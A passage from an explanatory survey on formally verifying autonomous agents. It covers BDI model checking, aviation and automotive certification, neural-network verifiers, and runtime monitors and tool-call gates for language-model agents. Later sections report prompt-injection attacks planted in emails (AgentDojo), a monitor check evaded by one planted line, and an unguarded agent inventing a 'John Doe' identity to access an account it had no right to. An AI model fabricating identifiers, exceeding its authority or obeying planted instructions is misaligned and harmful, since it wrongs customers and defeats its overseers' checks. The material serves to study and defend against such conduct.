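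The second model was also less general. It included only one intruder, which flew at a constant height and never changed course. Webster and colleagues point out that adding physical detail can leave parts of the agent unchecked, and recommend using several models with different amounts of detail.

Model checking also found a fault that the simulated flights had missed. The agent received a fuel reading at three points in its mission but deleted its old belief after only two of them. It could therefore hold two conflicting beliefs about its fuel level and approve a route for which it lacked fuel. The simulated aircraft always carried enough fuel, so the fault never caused a problem. AJPF found it in under six minutes. After the programmers added the missing deletion, AJPF took almost two hours to confirm that every fuel belief is eventually deleted. No aviation rule mentions this requirement,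 so a check based only on the Rules of the Air could have missed the fault.

### Is it enough to decide like a pilot?

Webster and colleagues say that their approach establishes, to a limited extent, that an autonomous system is equivalent to a human pilot. One can reasonably argue that this counts as evidence, because the agent doesn't get tired and the model checker covers every combination of inputs in its model, while an examiner judges a pilot on a sample of situations.

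But a flying test works partly because the examiner can assume that a person who handles the tested situations well also has ordinary common sense. An agent's success in the same situations doesn't support that assumption. A pilot might smell smoke before any alarm sounds, or realise that a controller has confused two aircraft, but an agent would do so only if it had a suitable percept and plan.

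Good pilots also know when breaking a rule is the safest choice. Webster and colleagues accept that it sometimes is, but the properties they checked include no general test for when to do so. Some rules also require judgement to apply, such as the requirement that aircraft leave the landing area "as soon as it is possible to do so". In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, Costello and Xu (2020) wrote that no clear path existed for certifying a vehicle to make decisions then reserved for qualified pilots.

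Webster and colleagues assumed accurate sensors and a remote pilot who could take control at any time. Their study therefore supports only the claim that the agent makes certain specified decisions correctly if its information is correct.

### Three layers of behaviour

Fisher and colleagues propose dividing an autonomous system into three layers so that regulators can assess each in a suitable way.

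- The **reactions** layer contains low-level control, such as keeping an aircraft on its heading.
- The **rules** layer contains explicit requirements for behaviour, such as the Rules of the Air.
- The **principles** layer contains more general priorities for situations in which the rules conflict or don't apply, such as protecting people before property.

Suppose an unmanned aircraft loses its engine over a town. The reactions layer keeps it gliding steadily. If no landing site satisfies every rule about distance from buildings, the principles layer has to choose the site that puts the fewest people at risk. Engineers could assess the gliding with existing control standards and flight tests. They could model-check the agent's choice, much as Dennis and colleagues checked that a robot's consequence engine ranks its options correctly.

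This division lets a regulator reuse existing rulebooks for much of the system. The principles layer is harder to certify because someone must first decide what the principles are and when they override a rule. Fisher and colleagues note that German law at the time didn't allow drivers to break speed limits even to save a life. A car whose principles let it do so could be illegal in Germany and acceptable elsewhere.

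### A small assurance case

An assurance case shows how a proof about an agent fits with other evidence. Suppose a manufacturer wants to claim that its aircraft stays at least 500 feet from any single aircraft that approaches head-on, within stated limits on speed and weather. The argument could use six claims.

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The sensor reports every such intruder at 16,700 feet or more | Flight tests in the permitted weather |
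| If the agent believes there is an intruder, it selects the avoidance phase | Model checking of the agent |
| It does so within two seconds | Timing analysis on the aircraft's computer |
| The resulting manoeuvre keeps the aircraft at least 500 feet apart | A proof about motion, simulation and flight tests |
| The aircraft runs the program that AJPF checked, and the interpreter executes it correctly | Version control, tests or proofs of the interpreter, and tool qualification |
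| The aircraft flies only within the stated limits | Operating procedures and monitoring in service |

The proof directly supports only the second claim. The third matters because two aircraft closing at a combined 250 knots cover 16,700 feet in about 40 seconds. If the agent took five seconds to reach the sensor in its sequence of requests, it would lose an eighth of that time, and the AJPF property would still be true.

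Suppose the sensor misses 1 intruder in 1,000, the manoeuvre fails in 1 case in 10,000, and the agent makes the wrong decision in another 1 in 10,000. If everything else works, the chance of failure in an encounter is at most 12 in 10,000. A proof that eliminated the agent's errors would reduce this limit only to 11 in 10,000, so the manufacturer would gain much more from a better sensor.

An assurance case can also give false confidence, because its writers usually want to show that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An official review found serious errors in the aircraft's safety case and a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. Reviewers of an autonomous aircraft should therefore look for ways each claim could be false. For example, the sensor may be unable to detect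 another aircraft against the sun.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

None of the older standards was written for functions learned from data. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities in September that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of such a system, which undermines the requirements tracing central to DO-178C. In 2021 an SAE International committee published *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a review of why existing aviation standards can't be reliably used for artificial intelligence.

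The committee and its European counterpart are writing a machine-learning standard, known as ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. By late October 2026 it was still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed a target of 31 December. A supporting report on reinforcement learning isn't due until June 2027.

EASA's rules are also unfinished. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, EASA had not responded to them by September, and a second proposal will adapt the framework to particular areas of aviation. In the meantime, EASA applies its earlier concept papers to individual projects through special conditions, extra requirements for designs that the normal rules don't cover.

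EASA's latest concept paper, released for comment in June (EASA, 2026), is the most relevant to agent programs. It adds symbolic AI, which probably includes BDI agents, and "advanced automation", in which a person may be remote or absent. EASA's September paper still listed the question of who is responsible for such a system's decisions as one for regulators to ask.

The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It favours introducing AI gradually and distinguishes systems that stop learning before use from those that continue to learn in service. The roadmap sets out principles and planned work but gives applicants no procedure for obtaining approval.

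Car regulation is further along. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 with guidance for AI components. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before a full international standard is ready.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules require a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after sale, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The January draft required systems to drive at least as safely as "a competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026), but it set no single performance threshold (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers and authorities therefore have to judge what evidence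 is enough, and guidance on the rules was still in draft before a September meeting.

The forum adopted identical rules under two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The US, Canada and China voted for the version under a 1998 agreement, which doesn't provide for this recognition. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quoted a UN official who expected the rules to take effect in January 2027. Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about a month after adoption, but rules under the 1958 agreement normally take effect at least six months after adoption, so January is more plausible for that version.

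### Has a certified product relied on agent verification?

No manufacturer appears to have announced a certified product whose approval relied on verifying a BDI agent. Certification evidence is usually confidential, so an unpublished case is possible. The unmanned aircraft study used a virtual prototype, and the platooning study tested its agent in a simulator and on small rovers.

Airbus has replaced some unit tests of flight software with proofs, and DO-333 provides a route for others to do so, so regulators' attitude to proof is unlikely to be the main obstacle to certifying an agent program. To follow that route, a manufacturer would have to qualify the AJPF model checker or check its results in another way. It would also have to justify the interpreter and every assumption about the environment. Webster and colleagues said in 2014 that authorities couldn't accept AJPF's evidence until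 the tool had gone through a rigorous qualification analysis.

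## Why are learned policies hard to verify?

A learned policy is a trained mapping from observations to actions, usually stored in a neural network. Suppose an engineer replaces the warehouse robot's plans with a network trained using rewards for deliveries and penalties for collisions. The engineer can still require that the robot never charges away from the dock, since that concerns its outward behaviour. But □(**A** accelerate → **B** safe) no longer means anything, because the network contains only numerical weights, none of which is the belief `safe`.

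For many trained functions, nobody can write down the required behaviour. Engineers train a network to recognise pedestrians because they can't define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values. Verifiers therefore often check *local robustness*, which means that no small change to the pixels of a given image changes the network's answer. This is useful but much weaker than showing that the network recognises pedestrians correctly, because a network that labels every image "no pedestrian" is also perfectly robust.

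Learned policies are also hard to re-verify after retraining. A programmer who adds a rule to a GOAL agent only has to prove that the new rule preserves the existing invariants. Retraining, by contrast, adjusts many weights at once, and each weight can affect the output for many inputs. Correcting one error can therefore break a property that held before, so the verifier generally has to repeat every proof about the network.

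Researchers have made the most progress on a different difficulty, the number of cases that a proof has to cover.

### Splitting a network into cases

Many networks consist mainly of *rectified linear units* (ReLUs). A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is *active* and outputs the sum. Otherwise it is *inactive* and outputs 0. Once we know which units are active, the network is a linear function, which is easy to check. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns of activity, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

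Suppose a network with two ReLUs receives the robot's distance x from the centre of an aisle, between −1 and 1 metres, and outputs a braking command y:

a = max(0, x)  b = max(0, −x)  y = a + b

We want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

1. **Bound each unit.** Since x is between −1 and 1, a and b are each between 0 and 1, so y is between 0 and 2. This doesn't prove the property. It doesn't refute it either, because a and b can't both be 1.
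2. **Assume the first unit is active.** Then x is between 0 and 1, so b is 0 and y is at most 1.
3. **Assume the first unit is inactive.** Then x is between −1 and 0, so a is 0 and y is again at most 1.

The property holds in both cases. Two units have four possible patterns, but one split was enough because fixing the first unit also fixed the second.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed that a tool could use this on networks with a practical purpose. They extended the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs directly and split a unit into cases only when necessary. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to determine which case applied to each of the others.

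The test case was an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. A set of 45 neural networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs gave the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and its five outputs scored the possible advisories: "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to either side.

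Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on most of the networks and others on only one. They proved in about 11 hours that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an intruder directly ahead. Checking another property on 41 networks took more than four and a half days, and the tool ran out of time on the other four.

A failed property can reveal an error in the specification or in the network. Katz and colleagues tested the property that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is far away and much slower. It was false for 35 of the 36 networks tested. They then decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory. The specification was wrong, even though the researchers had a complete lookup table to consult when writing it. A different property exposed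 a real disagreement between a network and the table, which developers planned to correct by retraining. Every proof about that network would then have to be redone.

### What the tools can handle in 2026

The annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs rival tools on the same problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, either proving the property or finding a counterexample within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The most successful tools still combine bounds with splitting, but they calculate much better bounds and run on graphics processors.

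| Networks | Parameters in each | Property | Problems solved by the winning tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten properties from 2017 | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to an image don't change its label | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The same, for changes to between one and all of the pixels | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small changes to an image don't change its label | 123 of 200 |

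The winning tool's own team proposed the CIFAR-100 and transformer problems and left out those that a simpler method could already prove, so these scores don't measure how well the tools do on typical images. The table does show that network size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG-16, but their attention layers involve multiplication and other operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this benchmark contains few if any known counterexamples, so it would be unlikely to expose false proofs. ACT lost points for ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere.

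Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. One network in the competition, trained to sort small photographs into ten categories, classified 57% of unaltered images correctly. For 35% of the images, a tool could also prove that the answer stays correct when every colour value changes by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

The verifiers themselves can be wrong. In a competition between verifiers, the tool in fourth place gave 94 incorrect or unsupported answers, and the winner gave one. Organisers can test a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but tools don't yet have to supply proofs that a separate program could check. Such proofs would be especially useful for tools like Vibecheck, which two developers built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. Vibecheck came second with no incorrect answers. Rounding can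 also cause errors, because many tools assume exact arithmetic while the installed network uses approximate numbers.

### From one output to a whole flight

Every property in the table concerns a single use of a network. A policy acts repeatedly, and each action changes what it observes next, so a network can choose the best available action at every step and still end in an accident.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) includes an example called VerticalCAS, in which small networks advise a pilot every second whether to climb or descend. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below an intruder for the next ten seconds. Suppose the intruder is 129 feet below and the aircraft is descending at 25.5 feet per second. The benchmark allows a maximum upward acceleration of a third of gravity, or 10.7 feet per second squared.

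- After one second, the gap is 129 − 25.5 + 5.4 = 108.9 feet, and the aircraft is descending at 14.8 feet per second.
- After two seconds, the gap is 108.9 − 14.8 + 5.4 = 99.5 feet.

The requirement fails whatever the network advises, because the aircraft needed an earlier warning. At 22.5 feet per second, the tools proved the requirement for a pilot who always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but found a violation with the same networks for a pilot who chooses the least helpful acceleration.

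Tools prove such requirements using *closed-loop reachability analysis*. The analysis starts from a set of possible states, bounds the network's outputs over that set, bounds the resulting motion, and repeats this for every step. Each bound includes a few states that the system can't reach, and the next step's starting set includes them too.

Approximation errors can grow very quickly. Suppose a robot is x metres from its target and its controller halves the distance at each step, so u = −x/2 and the new distance is x + u. If x starts between 1 and 2, the true distance after one step is between 0.5 and 1. A tool that bounds u separately from x gets a range of −1 to −0.5 for u, and adding this to the range for x gives 0 to 1.5. The calculated range is now 1.5 times as wide as the starting range, although the true range is only half as wide. After ten steps, the true range is about a millimetre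 wide and the calculated one is about 58 metres wide.

Real tools avoid much of this by tracking how u depends on x, but not all of it. In a spacecraft docking problem, simulated runs looked stable while the set that the tool CORA calculated grew out of control. None of the four tools in the competition proved the full requirement, though JuliaReach proved it with the range of starting velocities cut in half.

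Dividing the starting states into smaller sets also reduces the error, but the number of sets multiplies with each variable. For a drone with 12 state variables, CROWN-Reach used 1,024 sets and took 58 minutes, while CORA, which represents sets differently, took 33 seconds. None of the competition's controllers had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, so closed-loop analysis is far behind the analysis of single outputs.

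### Shields, trees and certificates

Some researchers put a *shield* around the network to block unsafe actions, rather than analysing the network itself. Like the Simplex switch, a shield intervenes while a crash can still be avoided, and it needs no proof about the complex controller. A tool can calculate the shield from a finite model of the environment. The tool starts with every state that isn't a collision and repeatedly removes any state in which no action is certain to keep the system inside the set. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to keep the system in the remaining states.

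This protection depends on the model's accuracy. If the floor is wet or a camera misses an obstacle, the shield may allow a collision. Like other runtime safety checks, a shield doesn't ensure that the robot completes its task.

Another method, VIPER, trains a decision tree to imitate the network. It runs the current tree, records what the network would have done in the states the tree reached, and trains a new tree on the results. It gives more weight to states where a wrong choice would have the worst consequences. A tree with 500 leaves has only 500 cases, each with simple conditions such as `distance < 2`, so a verifier can analyse it much like an ordinary program.

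The resulting theorem applies only to the tree, so engineers have to deploy the tree and accept any loss of performance. They still need a model of the environment to prove anything about behaviour over time. The method works best when each input is meaningful on its own, because a reader can make sense of a condition on distance but not one on the brightness of a single pixel.

*Certificates* avoid the accumulation of error. A certificate is a function V that is at most some limit c in every starting state and above c in every unsafe state. If V is at most c before a step, it must also be at most c afterwards. By induction, the system never reaches an unsafe state. For the robot approaching its target, V = |x| is a certificate with c = 2, because halving x never increases |x|. This proves that |x| never exceeds 2 metres in a run of any length, whereas the interval calculation became useless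 within ten steps.

Developers can train V as a second network alongside the policy, then use a network verifier to check the conditions. VNN-COMP included 12 such problems, for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools each proved that six of the certificates were valid and found counterexamples to the other six, so trained certificates still need to be checked. In another benchmark, two tools settled all 80 questions about the stability of a simplified drone, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, while the other tools produced no proofs.

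That benchmark replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them. The proofs therefore apply to the approximation, and someone still has to bound how much it differs from a real drone. Certifying systems with cameras is even harder, because V would require a model of how each movement changes the image.

Training can also make closed-loop analysis easier, even without a certificate. Sasaki and colleagues compared two controllers for a robot that must avoid an obstacle. One learned from single points, as is usual, and the other from whole sets of possible states. The verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

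### An agent that relearns its own actions

Engineers can also keep learning out of the part that makes decisions, as Dennis and colleagues do in their designs. But a robot that works for years may need to learn about itself, because its wheels and motors wear out. In *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020) propose a way for a GWENDOLEN agent to do this. The agent keeps a *self-model*, which describes the conditions each action needs and the results it should have.

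Suppose a Mars rover repeatedly takes too long to drive from one waypoint to another.

1. The agent compares the result with the self-model and detects a failure. If the failures persist, it marks the action as deprecated.
2. A planner looks for a replacement among the existing actions, such as a different route.
3. If none is good enough, a learning algorithm produces a new description of the action, perhaps with a longer driving time.
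4. The planner patches the agent's plans, and AJPF checks them again before the rover uses them.

This keeps the learned part readable, since a new driving time is easier to inspect than changed weights. But the program must still be verified again whenever the plans change, and AJPF checks can take hours. Stringer and colleagues hope to identify changes that don't require a new check, but leave the conditions for such changes to future work. They also warn that the design may not suit systems such as drones, for which learning from failure is dangerous and a controlled stop would be safer.

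The paper describes a research programme and reports no implementation. Its monitoring procedure, as printed, would need some repair because it marks an action as failed if the expected results are missing while the action is still in progress. Read literally, it would mark every journey as failed before the rover arrived.

Even a successful check would show only that the new plans work if the learned descriptions are true. If the wheels keep deteriorating, the new driving time will also become wrong. The design assumes that every report the agent receives is correct, so it can't handle a faulty sensor that makes a working motor look broken.

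### Do symbolic agents only move the problem?

Symbolic agents arguably avoid these difficulties only by moving them into perception and the environment model. The verified cruise control agent accelerates only if it believes `safe`. If a network computes that belief from camera images, the car's safety depends on a network with no complete specification and far too many cases to enumerate. AJPF's theorem still holds after this network is retrained, but only because the theorem doesn't cover whether the belief is accurate.

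This argument is right about the safety of the whole car. A proof about the car's decisions doesn't help if the network misses a pedestrian, and calling the network "perception" doesn't make it easier to verify. However, a network that steers directly from camera images has the same perception problem, and its decisions are hidden in the same weights. Separating perception from decisions at least lets verifiers find errors in the decisions, such as the missing plans in the satellite agent, which better sensors would not have fixed.

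The separation can also give the perception network a task that is easier to specify. One VNN-COMP benchmark combines a network that generates road images with one that estimates the distance to the vehicle in each image. The generator receives the true distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings. The property to verify is that the estimated distance stays close to the true one, which is much nearer to what a driver needs than robustness to altered pixels. The two best tools each solved 20 of the 21 problems, proving the property in 8 and finding counterexamples in 12. The environment model is now a trained network too, and a proof covers only the images it can produce. A real road may contain things that never appear in those images.

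The benefit of separating the network from the agent depends on which beliefs the network supplies. Engineers can check a belief such as `distance < 20` against measurements. Forming a belief such as `pedestrian_will_cross` takes most of the judgement that a careful driver needs. If the network supplies that belief and the agent only brakes in response, verifying the agent proves very little about how well the car drives.

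## What can be verified when a language model makes the decisions?

A language-model agent reads an instruction, then calls tools such as an email client or a payment service and reads the results until it treats the task as finished. The trained network that makes its decisions is usually far too large for network verifiers. Even GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model, has about 150 times as many parameters as the VGG-16 image classifier. Ferrando's *Watchdogs and Oracles* adds that providers keep updating their models, so a proof about one version might soon be out of date.

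A language model agent can affect the world only through its tool calls. To pay invoice 17, for example, the model has to produce a call such as `pay(17)`, which ordinary software then executes. The log of calls and results is a sequence of discrete events, so a verifier can state temporal properties of it without knowing how the network works.

### What the log leaves out

This interface is much narrower than a BDI agent's. Of the five operators in AJPF's property language, the ones for actions and percepts still apply, because the log records what the agent did and what its tools returned. The operators for beliefs, goals and intentions have nothing to refer to. A verifier can check whether the agent paid invoice 17, but not whether it believed someone had approved the payment.

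Ferrando (2026) warns in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that a language model's statement, such as "the manager has approved this", is not evidence of approval. Nor is it a belief in the BDI sense, because the model can write one thing and do another. If the model pays an unapproved invoice, investigators can't tell from the calls alone whether it misread an email or ignored the rule.

Without a plan library, a verifier can't list what the agent might do next. The only safe over-approximation is to assume that the agent may make any available call at any time. Under that assumption, the agent could break almost every rule, so a proof has to rely on the software between the model and its tools.

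### Turning the rule into a formula

Consider the rule "no payment before approval". Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, write rules of this kind in a logic with data and past-time operators. For invoices, the formula is

□ ∀i (pay(i) → ◆ approved(i))

Here ∀i means "for every invoice i" and ◆ means "at some moment up to now". A careless translator might write □(pay → ◆ approved) instead, which allows every later payment once anyone has approved any invoice. A checker would accept either formula because both are grammatical. Even the better formula lets the agent pay €5,000 on an approval for €500, so a careful version would include the amount and the payee.

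Language models can translate a task into a formal specification, but the specification can be valid and still describe the wrong task. In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) tested translation into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes a planning problem by its starting state and goal. They converted each answer and the correct version into graphs of objects and facts, filled in anything the goal implied, and checked whether the graphs matched. Of GPT-4o's answers, 96.1% were grammatical and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The best model with extra training described the right problem in 34.2% of its answers.

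These figures come from 2024 models tested on planning problems, not safety rules, in three toy domains such as stacking blocks. Many of the errors were also less serious than the totals suggest. The models often added object types that the supplied domain didn't use, and ignoring these types raised accuracy a lot. The gap between solvable and correct answers is still a good reason not to trust a formula just because a tool accepts it.

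Newer benchmarks are broader, but correctness is hard to measure outside the original domains. *PDDLCoder* (2026) introduces a benchmark that also requires the model to infer the preconditions and effects of actions. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) used six domains, but could check the meaning of the answers in only three and compared their structure in the rest.

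For a single rule, a person can test the formula on short examples. If approving invoice 17 and then paying invoice 18 satisfies the formula, the translation is wrong.

### Checking a plan before it runs

Suppose the agent proposes this plan:

1. `read_invoice(17)`
2. `request_approval(17)`
3. `pay(17)`

A checker that treats a request for approval as approval would accept the plan. A sound checker must consider both possible answers, and if the manager refuses, step 3 breaks the rule. The plan should therefore have the agent pay only if the manager approves. Even then, the check covers only the plan, and the model may depart from it at any step.

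Developers can reduce a language model's freedom by fixing the order of steps in a workflow graph. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for language-model agents. One tool it describes, AgentProof, extracts such graphs from four common agent frameworks and checks graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Of 18 workflows examined with the tool, 55% failed a policy requiring a human approval step. This check is useful for a routine payment process, but not for an agent that decides its steps as it runs.

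### Blocking the call

A monitor can enforce the rule on any agent whose payments pass through it. It stores the approved invoice numbers and checks each payment against them.

| Event | Approved invoices | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The approval system confirms invoice 17 | 17 | |
| The agent calls `pay(17)` | 17 | Allow |
| The agent calls `pay(18)` | 17 | Block |
| The approval system confirms invoice 18 | 17, 18 | |
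| The agent calls `pay(18)` | 17, 18 | Allow |

An ordinary monitor that treated attempts as payments would report a permanent violation at the third event. If the system blocked every call after a violation, the agent could never pay invoice 18, even with approval. Ferrando therefore separates attempts from completed effects. The blocked attempt stays in the audit log, but the next decision depends on the approvals and completed payments.

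Ferrando proves that such a gate prevents every violation under four conditions:

1. Every payment passes through the gate.
2. Decisions and payments happen one at a time, so the gate always has the correct history.
3. The gate rejects every payment that would break the rule before the money leaves.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the gate, really does stop the payment.

As with the Simplex switch, the proof holds whatever the model does, but it doesn't cover an agent that can also pay through a web browser. The agent must also be unable to forge the approvals that the gate receives.

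Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, provide a small language for such gates. The payment rule might look like this:

```
rule @require_approval
trigger pay
check !is_approved
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Before each payment, the program checks whether the invoice is approved and asks the user if it isn't. A rule can instead stop the agent, run a fixed action or make the model reconsider. The developer has to write the `is_approved` test in ordinary code, and the guarantee depends on that code being correct.

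Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe code executions. In their results, 333 of 422 attempts to run code in response to risky instructions (79%) triggered a rule. In 58 of the remaining cases, the researchers found that the code didn't contain the flaw the instruction had asked for. Excluding those cases gives 91%, which is probably the source of the reported figure. Human inspectors judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless.

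In tests with a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The rules also prevented violations in all eight driving scenarios. However, the researchers wrote the rules for the code and household tests from the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks, so those tests don't measure protection against risks nobody anticipated. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

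### Does blocking unsafe calls make the task safe?

An agent that can't pay an invoice still has to choose its next action. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied this in 2,970 simulated conversations with airline and shop customers. The agents had to follow rules such as checking a customer's identity before changing an order. In one version, a second copy of the same language model checked each proposed tool call against the rules and sent rejected calls back for revision.

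This guard reportedly intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking calls, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without a violation.

| Model and setting | Completed, no guard | Completed safely, no guard | Completed, with guard | Completed safely, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
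| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe completion was about as rare without the guard as with it, and in three of the four settings it was slightly higher with the guard. The table therefore doesn't support the claim by Dantas and colleagues that enforcement reduces safe completion because agents look for other unsafe routes. The agents also failed to complete most tasks, safely or unsafely, which limited how high the safe figures could be.

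The 94% figure, which comes from GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, is hard to interpret. With the guard, 20.9% of conversations there ended in a completed task with a violation, compared with 21.2% without it. A guard that stopped nearly all violations should have made a larger difference. It probably missed many invented customer details, which were the most common violation there. In one conversation without the guard, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The system accepted this, and the agent completed the task on an account it had no right to open.

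Sah and colleagues found that a guard that reads text is poor at detecting whether an identifier came from a real search. They propose an ordinary program that rejects any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result. For the payment agent, this check would catch an invented invoice number, but not a real one that the agent chose by mistake.

Another option is to help the agent find an acceptable call. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which constrains the model as it generates a call so that the call follows the rules. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and its task performance from 66.1% to 70.6%. Preventing forbidden calls therefore doesn't have to make an agent less useful, although this result comes from closed domains with known rules.

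Most of these numbers could change a lot with further research. Dantas and colleagues give their lowest certainty rating, "very low", to seven of the nine main claims they assess, including the PDDL and Sah results. They rate the other two "moderate": that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on Agent-SafetyBench, a benchmark of 2,000 test cases, and that over 90% of translations into temporal logic are grammatical. These ratings are generous, because the reviewers started each claim at "high", while the usual guidelines start observational evidence at "low".

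### Predicting what the agent will do

A Markov model can estimate the risk before the agent makes a forbidden call. ProbGuard, also called Pro2Guard, groups an agent's logged situations into states and learns how often the agent moves from each state to the next. It then calculates the probability that the agent will reach an unsafe state. AgentGuard learns a Markov decision process while the agent runs and checks this process with a probabilistic model checker.

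Suppose the logs show that after a refusal, the payment agent pays anyway with probability 0.1, gives up with probability 0.6 and asks again with probability 0.3. Managers refuse half of all requests. If x is the probability that a refusal eventually leads to an unapproved payment, then

x = 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 × x

so x is about 0.12. A monitor with a threshold of 0.1 would warn the operator immediately after the refusal.

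Dantas and colleagues report that ProbGuard warned of driving violations up to 15.84 seconds in advance without false alarms. In household tasks, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% while the agent still completed 80% of its tasks. The method has statistical bounds on its accuracy, but these apply only if future runs resemble the logged ones.

A new language model or prompt can break that assumption. Suppose the developer adds "pay urgent invoices quickly" to the prompt, and the probability of paying after a refusal rises to 0.3. The true risk is then about 0.35, but the old risk estimate is still 0.12. Learning during operation corrects this only gradually. If the monitor pools 1,000 old refusals with 100 new ones, it estimates the probability of paying after a refusal at about 0.12 instead of 0.3. Developers therefore need to collect new data after each change, or at least give old data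 less weight.

The states can also omit information that affects a language model's next call, such as an email it read twenty steps earlier. Adding more history to each state makes the state model more realistic but leaves fewer examples of each state to learn from.

### Replayed logs and live agents

Kekatos and colleagues used a monitor called MonPoly to test general rules on recorded runs from existing benchmarks. In the AgentDojo benchmark, attackers plant instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. The rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o (70%), but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29%). If one run in 1,000 contained a successful attack, operators would get more than 400 false alarms for each real one.

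The false alarms came mainly from missing data. AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals, so the rule "no payment before approval" flags every payment. In the banking tasks, the rules caught 97% of successful attacks and flagged 79% of harmless runs. Better records would help, but attackers can write into them too. Some rules checked whether a payee had appeared earlier in the log. A simple version of this check missed 94 to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged when an attacker planted one line. Linking each payee to the search that returned it stopped this attack.

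Replaying logs lets researchers compare rules on identical behaviour without running a model. But it can't show what an agent would do after the monitor blocked a call. The agent might ask for approval, give up or invent an identifier. A false alarm in a log also doesn't mean the task would have failed, because the user might have approved the payment.

Simulation with a live agent can answer such questions. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) used simulated medical evacuations and other missions to test a gate that checks each call an agent makes before allowing it. The gate combines checks of location, timing and text, and tries each call on a copy of the simulated world first. In one example, an agent obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line,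 and adds a note that the cargo includes ammunition. Each step looks acceptable alone, but crossing the line would misuse the marking.

A planner that didn't know the rules broke them in most missions without the gate and in none with it. When the gate refused a call, the planner still reached an acceptable outcome in four out of five missions. This recovery rate is much higher than in Sah and colleagues' study, but the tasks and agents were too different for a direct comparison. The researchers also found that the protection fails if the agent has a tool the gate doesn't cover or if someone can forge the evidence.

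### Guaranteed safe AI

A gate can enforce a rule about payments, but not a broader requirement such as "don't cause the company to go bankrupt". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general approach to such requirements with three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
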